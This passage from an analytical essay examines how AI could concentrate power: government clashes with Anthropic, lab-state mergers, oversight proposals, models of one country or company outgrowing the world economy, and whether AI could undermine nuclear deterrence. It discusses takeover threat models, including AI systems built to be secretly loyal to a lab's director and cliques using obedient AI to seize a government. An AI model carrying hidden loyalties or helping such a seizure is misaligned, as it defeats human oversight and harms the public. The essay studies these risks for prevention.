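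The courts split over the government's measures against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company, finding that the government had punished it for criticising the administration. She called the measures "illegal and baseless", and found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked when it assessed the risk. Anthropic had no back door into the copies of Claude in national-security systems. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that builds restrictions into a model might also build in one that stops it doing necessary military work. Forethought's worry about secret loyalties also rests on the fact that the developer shapes the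 model before the army receives it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, which the company thought would expose firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

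The Pentagon did not get Claude without its restrictions, and Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic limited the damage by persuading a federal judge, but a company trying to overthrow the government could not expect a judge's help.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal security checks on the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations.

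On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first major use of export law directly against AI models, whereas earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

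The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also promised officials access to models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for more testing but complained about "the government picking the customers".

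The government clearly had the upper hand in June, when it needed only a letter. But the letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it, and its restrictions applied only to foreigners. A group of American executives plotting to seize power would have lost customers under the letter but kept the model, the chips and their own access. To stop them, officials would have had to find out about the plot and then either send people to the data centres or order the cloud companies to shut the model down.

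The hard part for a government may be knowing that a company is acting against it. Anthropic thought the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 could be the result of a misunderstanding over security flaws, according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology too, although she thought its real motive was retaliation. Officials could also misunderstand a company that was deliberately hiding something.

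### A merger of company and state

A government and its leading labs might combine instead of fighting. Forethought notes that a congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Governments might want such a project to pool compute, keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, or stay ahead of China.

A national project could pull ahead much more easily than a company. If American labs together did 60 per cent of the world's AI research, a merged project would begin ahead of everyone else combined, while a lab with a fifth of the research would have to become four times as productive to match the rest of the world. Forethought thinks centralisation could produce a lead of many years. The merged project would also have the support of the army, the police and the tax office.

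The group in control could still be very small. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, a classified council of officials and lab executives runs all American AI development, and one company holds three of its nine seats. If the council decides by majority, five members can control it, so the company needs only two more votes. A similarly small group ran the Manhattan Project, but it needed more than 100,000 workers, while the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers.

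Forethought goes further and imagines a project whose single director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He has them make every later system secretly loyal to him as well, and the army then buys those systems. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to make the project coup-proof if they do. Two of its general proposals would help. One is to spread decisions over many people, and the other is to share AI's strategic abilities with auditors, the executive and the legislature.

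A government could also buy shares. In June Trump said the US government might take stakes in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One precedent is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, the stake would be worth $70 billion. Such a stake wouldn't let officials decide how the company used its models. It could also make them reluctant to break the company up, because the government's shares might lose value.

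Some people want the government to own AI companies outright. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer argues against such demands in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution has brought similar calls, always on the ground that the technology is too powerful to leave alone. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects that the labs welcome government intervention to shed legal liabilities and steady their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Nationalisation would take control of the models from company executives, but it could give that control to a president who already commands the army.

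### Proposals to watch and stop the labs

Other proposals would leave the labs in private hands but let outsiders inspect and stop them. In June, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November, he outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

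Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the proposed rules. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's. A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

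The outside evaluators would do most to prevent a seizure of power, because a chief executive could not dismiss them as easily as a security team that asks awkward questions. They could also see the lab's unreleased models, though they might still miss a model's secret loyalty.

The waiting period would mostly slow AI development. If a lab needed 90 days to build each generation of models and started only after the previous one was cleared, a 90-day wait would cut its output from four generations a year to two. The real slowdown would be smaller, because labs could keep using the older model for research during the wait. The wait would not stop a clique from using a finished model to break into a ministry. Forethought proposes a rule aimed more directly at the build-out, which would forbid private companies to develop powerful AI-designed weapons without substantial government oversight.

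Labs have taken some of these steps, but their commitments are voluntary, and a leader planning a coup could drop them. In September, several labs signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits, and Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

Binding rules can also be weak. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another framework, in which a government body called CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, so the rule's strength depends on CAISI's staffing. The present federal checks are confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework behind them. If nobody outside the executive branch knows the terms, neither Congress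 nor the public can tell whether officials are restraining a lab or making a private arrangement with it.

### Whether the rules would entrench the leaders

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, compares the federal oversight Amodei favours to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects it to cause long delays that would help China and to end in "pure regulatory capture", with the rules serving the companies they were meant to restrain, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Experts quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) also think the labs want to set the terms of their own safety rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the company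 winning it set the pace.

saanyaojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that big labs can hire lawyers and auditors to comply with regulation, while smaller ones struggle to pay for them. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 5 per cent of a $1 billion budget but only about an eighth of 1 per cent of Anthropic's $40 billion compute bill. This difference matters less at the frontier than it seems, because a developer with $1 billion is already about nine months behind and might fall outside rules written for the most powerful models.

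The waiting period could further entrench the leading labs. If all the top labs have to wait the same amount of time, whoever is ahead when the law takes effect will probably stay ahead. Regulators would also need the leading labs' help to design the tests, since few others have experience with such strong models.

A government power to block AI models could restrain companies, but it could also strengthen a president. A president with broad discretion could approve the models of friendly companies and delay those of critics. Judge Lin found that the government had already retaliated against one lab for its speech. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute. Courts could then check whether each decision was lawful, but if the process were slow, it would do little to stop a quick coup.

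Congress may not pass such a law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat backed the bill, an override would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks narrower measures might get that many votes, including protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a requirement for "kill switches". If a kill switch covered models running inside a lab, officials could use it to stop a clique whose access the June order would not have affected.

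## Whether a company or country could outgrow the rest of the world

A group that took over a government, or a lab whose government chose not to stop it, would still control only part of the world economy, but it might not have to fight for the rest. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might grow so much faster than the others that it ended up producing more than 99 per cent of world output, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the article speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

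### Accelerating growth

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern once AI systems and robots can do both physical work and desk work. Today a country can use its output to make more machines but not more workers. With AGI, it could also make AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up over time. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

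He describes accelerating growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast. As t approaches 1/(kY₀), the denominator approaches zero and output grows without limit. No real economy can have infinite output, so the equation must stop holding before that time.

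Suppose two isolated economies start with 55 and 45 per cent of world output. Halfway to its blow-up point, the leader has doubled its output but has only about 59 per cent of the total. Its share reaches 76 per cent at nine tenths of the way, and 90 per cent only at about 97 per cent of the way. If the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, it reaches these shares after about 17, 30 and 32 years. For most of that time, the rivalry would look fairly ordinary to the follower.

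By the time the leader has 90 per cent of total output, the follower's output has grown nearly fivefold. The follower is still about seven years behind, as it was at the start, but growth is now faster, so the same lag means a much larger gap in output. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output later doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

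The result depends heavily on the starting shares. If the leader starts with *a* per cent and the follower with *b* per cent, the leader must multiply its output by 8*b* / (*a* − *b*) to reach 90 per cent of the total.

| Leader's starting share | Growth the leader needs to reach 90% | Follower's growth in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 396-fold | 45-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
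| 70% | 6-fold | 1.6-fold |

A bare majority of world output therefore gives little advantage unless the economy can grow several hundredfold before it runs into limits. Davidson expects growth to stop eventually, once there is no better technology to find, and followers could then catch up. He suggests the leader could prevent this by taking resources nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would make its lead permanent. But a country with 60 per cent of output might get only 60 per cent of the energy, unless the first to arrive could take nearly all of it.

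The leader may not need 90 per cent. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean a technological lead of about 30 years, the time an economy now takes to double. This can't be a general rule. American output is about eight times British output, or three doublings, but the United States is not 90 years ahead of Britain in technology. Most of the difference in output comes from population. The rule would make more sense if AI systems did the work and a country's output no longer depended on its population.

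### Trade and supply chains

The equation assumes each country grows in isolation, but countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while all other countries formed one trading bloc, the bloc would start with about 75 per cent of world output and grow faster. The American share would fall to 17 per cent halfway to the time when the equation gives the bloc infinite output, and to less than 5 per cent nine tenths of the way there.

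A country with a quarter of world output could still outgrow the rest of the world if its rivals did not trade with each other. Suppose the United States had 25 per cent, China had 20 per cent and eleven other countries had 5 per cent each, all of them isolated. Nine tenths of the way to the time when its modelled output would become infinite, the United States would have about 64 per cent of world output. Davidson thinks the other countries would trade with each other, and that the United States couldn't bargain its way to a majority because its share would shrink towards zero if the talks failed.

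So the leader has to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson gives the precedent of Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If AI raised the ratio of American output to everyone else's by the same factor of eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of world output. China, starting from about a fifth, would reach two thirds. But Britain's rise took 400 years, and the United States would have to make the same gain with AI before other countries got the technology.

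A group of countries could reach a majority sooner. Davidson counts the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia as already having more than half. His round figures add up to 50.5 per cent (the top row of the table), so the group would lose its majority without Australia's 1.5 per cent.

A leader with most of the world's output would still depend on foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to build its own. Davidson considers a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. Shares of world output would not change, so a leader with more than half would still be on course to outgrow the rest. If output were doubling every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also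 separate from the others gradually, which he thinks more plausible, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

This works only if the break hurts everyone about equally. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent of world output loses two thirds of its output because it can't get chip-making machines, while the rest of the world loses one third. The leader's output falls to 20 per cent of the original world total and everyone else's to about 27 per cent. The leader now has only 43 per cent of what remains, so the equation favours the others. The country that depends most on AI also depends most on the chip supply chain, so it might well suffer the larger loss.

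### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that technology spreads, as it did when Japan and China caught up with richer countries. Even if AI let the leading country invent much faster than others could copy, its companies would have reasons to help other countries grow. AI systems need factories, materials and people to work with, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI company would therefore want to sell its services to a German manufacturer, which would build new robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there.

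Each sale would make both companies richer, but the rest of the world would also learn something about the technology from it. That would reduce the United States' future share of output, a loss neither company would bear. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many profitable sales, and its own AI companies might lose business to Chinese ones. Excluding friendly democracies from trade would also offend many Americans.

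Davidson names two situations in which a country might make the effort anyway. The United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending their export controls on AI chips. Or a small group might stage a coup and then try to outgrow the world, using obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. The group could block any trade that spread the technology, and it would not have to persuade exporters, voters or a legislature. A small controlling group would therefore have an advantage at this stage, though the country would still need an enormous economy.

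The last objection is that people might refuse to form a breakaway bloc because some of its members could later break away from the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. After seven such rounds, the bloc would have only two people. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop part of its economy from breaking away. The government's power to do this is less reassuring to citizens if a clique has taken over their country, because the clique would be the government.

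### One company against everyone else

A company would start with far less than a country, but it could coordinate its decisions more easily and avoid sales that helped its rivals. In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. This gives it nearly all the mental labour in the world, because AI systems would by then do far more thinking than people. To turn that labour into goods such as steel and robots, the company also needs physical capital, meaning buildings, machines and infrastructure. It must acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival catches up in AI.

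Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. No company could buy half of that, since even $1 trillion a year is more than the US government spends on physical capital. The company would have to own machines that could build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to grow. If its capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than everyone else's combined. If its capital doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion.

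Outgrowing the rest of the world would be easier if growth accelerated. If the pace of building doubled with every three doublings of the stock, the first doubling could be slower, taking about two months instead of one.

Davidson later decided that he had started his calculation at too early a point. The company could first use its AI to improve its software until progress on the existing chips ran out, then begin its industrial expansion with much better AI. He suggested more plausible figures: a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that could double their number in about a month, with the doublings getting faster. Constant monthly doubling would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion in six months. To reach $400 trillion, each doubling would have to take about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and by the end the capital would be doubling in about eight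 days.

Even $250 billion is more than twice what Anthropic raised in its November share sales. Most of a lab's existing assets, such as data centres, can help design a robot factory but can't build it.

The target might be lower than $400 trillion, because houses and offices make up much of the world's capital and do little to produce more of it. If only a quarter counted, the company would need $100 trillion. Each doubling would still have to be about 10 per cent faster than the last.

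Davidson requires a majority because producers learn from what they make. If the rest of the world gets equally good AI while it still has more capital than the company, it will build more robots in the next round, learn more from building them, and then grow faster. Smarter AI might let the company learn more from each robot, and the company would also have had time for more rounds of improvement. Given these advantages, he found the plan more plausible than he had at first, but he would still bet against it.

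### How fast factories and robots can double

Monthly doubling is far faster than anything seen so far. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how fast robot production is growing and how fast other industries grew when war suddenly raised demand. The table gives doubling times, which for the wartime industries are converted from yearly growth factors into months.

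| What grew | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Capital in the company scenario | 1 month |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months |
| American tank production, Second World War | 6 months |
| Humanoid robot production, 2022–2025 | 6 months |
| American fighter production, Second World War | 8 months |
| Four-legged robot production, 2022–2025 | 10 months |
| Soviet tank production, Second World War | 13 months |
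| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 16 months |
| Robotic arm production, 2022–2025 | 8 years |

Each of these figures is for the yearly output of one product. An economy's whole capital stock would be harder to double. A government at war can take factories, workers and steel from other industries to make more of one product, but an economy that is doubling everything has no other industries to take them from. The figure for humanoid robots is also unreliable because makers produced only about 16,000 of them in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

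Factories take time to build too. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is about the fastest that builders in China could manage. If a factory took six months to build and working capacity doubled every month, there would have to be 63 times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Doubling every month would require either much faster building or machines that did not need factories.

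The supply of parts would also limit growth. Humanoid robots need precision gearboxes at their joints, and current gearbox production could support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand rose hugely at the end of 2027. At $30,000 each, 10 million robots would be worth $300 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's physical capital. Their forecast assumes that human managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots building robots, which is the main reason to expect faster growth.

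Binder (2026) calculated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy, with robots building robots, could double its output about every year. The calculation uses official tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, and records of the equipment each one holds, to find the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

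A rougher calculation shows why the doubling time isn't as short as a month. With $4 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, reinvesting all output would add 25 per cent to the capital stock each year, doubling it in about three years even if nothing wore out. Binder gets a faster rate because the automated economy would make machinery, metals and buildings instead of consumer goods, and could run its factories for more hours each week.

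According to Binder, construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years. The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

The estimate assumes 2017 production methods and no new inventions, so better technology could make growth faster than estimated. But some limits may not show up in the tables. In a discussion of Binder's more detailed article, *The AI industrial explosion*, one reader thought the most advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start more chip factories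 earlier to make up for the delay. That is true of an economy already arranged for fast growth, but a company with a six-month lead would have to start with existing factories.

Another reader asked who would buy so many goods. People who wanted comfort might eventually stop buying more, but a ruler who wanted power could keep reinvesting in factories and weapons without needing customers. Binder expects competition to push countries to reinvest most of their output. If they reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

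Steady doubling also gives a leader much less than accelerating growth does. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year leads to four times the production. Once the follower begins to double at the same rate, the ratio stays at four. At this rate, a country with a quarter of world output would raise its share to only about 32 per cent with a six-month head start, and would need a head start of about 19 months to reach half. Davidson's argument therefore depends on both a lead and a growth rate that keeps rising after the followers have begun to grow.

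Other economists' models give far slower growth. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. If a country with a quarter of world output were the only one to get that extra growth, its share would be about 41 per cent after 20 years. But the results varied widely, and economies in which AI made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce were growing at least 25 points faster by 2045.

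### A small country with a six-month lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that followers would copy too slowly to catch up, replied to Davidson that even a small nation, such as Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world. He said it would need a head start of years, or perhaps months, in the software intelligence explosion, and other countries would have to refrain from attacking it or imposing a very strong embargo.

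He first imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 per cent of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He dropped this version because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. He instead assumed that Israel had superintelligent AI and that the United States needed six more months to get it, and admitted that this was unlikely.

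In that time, he thought, Israel could convert its factories to make advanced robots and earn almost unlimited income from software, drugs, films and consulting, which it would spend on minerals and other materials. By the time the Americans got comparable AI and began converting their factories, Israel would already be producing advanced robots and weapons in large numbers.

Israel produces about half of 1 per cent of world output. At four dollars of capital per dollar of output, its physical capital is worth about $2 trillion. That capital would have to double seven or eight times to match the rest of the world's. To do so in six months, it would have to double about every three and a half weeks. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would take more than seven years. Kokotajlo thought it entirely plausible, though less likely than not, that superintelligent AI could design tiny self-copying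 machines and build them within three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was more than 5 per cent.

Davidson also questioned whether Israel would be the one to benefit. An Israeli AI company would trade with many more foreign firms than Israeli ones, so the country would outgrow the world only if the company did so alone or merged with the state. Kokotajlo had assumed the two would cooperate closely, but he thought the company could outgrow the world alone. It would sell popular products to pay for materials and labour, and use them to build a robot economy that eventually no longer needed the money.

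That plan depends on other companies being willing to sell. Davidson's main example was ASML. The fastest way to make better chips would be to combine the leader's AI with ASML's knowledge and machines, but ASML could demand a large share of the profits. If it didn't like the offer, it could wait six months and deal with the country in second place.

Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, hack its files or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such firms already keep secrets on offline machines and in people's heads. Building up from ASML's suppliers would take months, because ASML's equipment represents many years of their output, and a three-month delay would use up half of a six-month lead. If the leader could sabotage its rivals and stay ahead for years, ASML could no longer wait, and Davidson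 thought this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

Governments would also take a share. If an Israeli or American company builds robots in Germany, the robots count as German output and the German government can tax them. Kokotajlo accepted that host countries would collect substantial revenue, but he doubted it would buy them much, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself. He compared the foreign-owned factories to those that European colonial powers built in Africa and Asia. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but thought the outcome less certain than Kokotajlo did.

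By the end they disagreed mainly about speed. Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow the world if it got more than half of the useful physical capital within six months of the end of the software explosion. But he thought it hard to know whether capital could double in under three months that soon after the explosion. A small country would also depend on imports at either growth rate. Israel, for example, would have to import most of its metals, so an embargo could stop its expansion while it was still small.

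### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Both Davidson's equation and the Israel example assume that growth feeds on itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asked when a temporary lead would become a decisive economic advantage, meaning a lead that economic feedback widens. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, and computing hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. After that, the feedbacks determine whether the gaps close.

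Without a shortage of hardware, two equations govern the result:

change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × use gap

A negative λx means the quality gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies, and a negative λz means the same for the gap in use. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, for example by learning from the data, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. When both λs are negative, the gaps widen if β × ρ is larger than λx × λz.

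Suppose each gap on its own would close by about a fifth a year, so that both λs are −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year. A lead can therefore become permanent in the model even though rivals constantly copy the technology.

If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI progress enough to outweigh copying, and the quality gap widens by itself. Sytsma treats this as the model's version of an intelligence explosion. A shortage of chips slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead, because the leader can use its extra income to buy more chips than the follower can afford.

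Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that ratio, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

| Leader's head start | Runs with a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs with a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
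| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Making the head start eight times as long raised the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points, so the feedbacks matter more than the length of the lead. In about a fifth of runs, the gap closed whatever the head start. In the rest, it was still widening after 20 years but had not reached 100-fold. The leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher.

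These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his inputs. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and his method made explosions common. He drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs started with a positive value. He says the ranges he used for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, have no empirical precedent.

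The upper limit for λx depends on several assumptions. AI software now improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, adding three times the current rate, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after the follower copies it. The limit is then 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and the share of runs with a positive λx would fall from five eighths to about two fifths.

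The totals can be roughly adjusted for different views of how likely an explosion is. About 78 per cent of the runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who thought an explosion had a 25 per cent chance of happening would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 24 per cent, and someone who thought it had a 10 per cent chance would put it at about 13 per cent.

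Even these figures depend on the model's simplifications. It has no third countries, alliances or trade in AI services, and λx stays the same for 20 years, so an explosion never runs out of improvements. Followers also don't copy faster when they are further behind. Sytsma notes that if they did, some of the gaps that grow endlessly in the model would instead level off at a large size. RAND's definition doesn't cover whether a richer bloc could force a poorer one to obey, which may be impossible if the poorer one has nuclear weapons.

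The gaps also take years to grow. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. In his summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that some took only about three years, while the median without an explosion was about 14.5 years. That is slow compared with a coup or a six-month race for factories, so other countries would have time to respond.

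Sytsma tested two such responses, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The more aggressive one restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and slowed its research. Its strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an explosion, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with one, or about 25 per cent if the response started earlier. The milder one, which limited the use of the leader's AI in other countries, almost never stopped an explosion.

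## Whether economic dominance would bring control over other states

A country could produce most of the world's output and still be unable to control other states. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection with Tom Davidson after Davidson argued that outgrowing the rest of the world was a route to a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country because both could respond with nuclear weapons on any issue their rulers cared about enough.

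Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and again in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons limit what a richer state can force on others. Before nuclear weapons, a rich state could usually build the larger army and win. But a poor state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, can make any victory over it unbearable. The outcome of disputes between nuclear powers therefore depends less on wealth than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk. Richer states can still impose sanctions or fight proxy wars, but they have to stop short of threatening a nuclear rival's territory or regime.

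The objection applies to only part of the world. The nine states with nuclear weapons contain a little under half of the world's people. The other states rely on allies or on being hard to occupy. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost to non-nuclear opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. But the United States left both wars when it no longer thought them worth the soldiers and money. A country with a vastly larger economy and machines to do the fighting might not reach that point.

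### Whether AI could remove the threat of retaliation

Davidson accepted that he should have dealt with nuclear weapons. He argued that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a huge technological lead, which would probably eventually let it remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. One reader added that a country with most of its industry in space could survive a nuclear attack on its home territory. Many people still living there could die in such an attack.

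Some writers are more confident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, predicts that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

An attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles fired in response. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks radar. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, but the defender can add noise and decoys. The American navy tracked Soviet submarines well during parts of the Cold War, but never well enough to make a first strike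 safe.

Missile launchers carried on lorries are more exposed. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and examining images is the kind of work AI does well. Still, a country can move its launchers more often, hide them under netting or build dummies, and none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

Attacking a country's command systems and disrupting its communications might delay nuclear retaliation without preventing it, because some countries have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case. The Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leadership had been destroyed.

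Missile defence depends mostly on money. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. That is $175 billion a year, about six times North Korea's annual economic output.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could change these costs by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, but only for the country with the AI lead. That country could then afford far more satellites and interceptors, while its rival would still pay the old price for each new missile.

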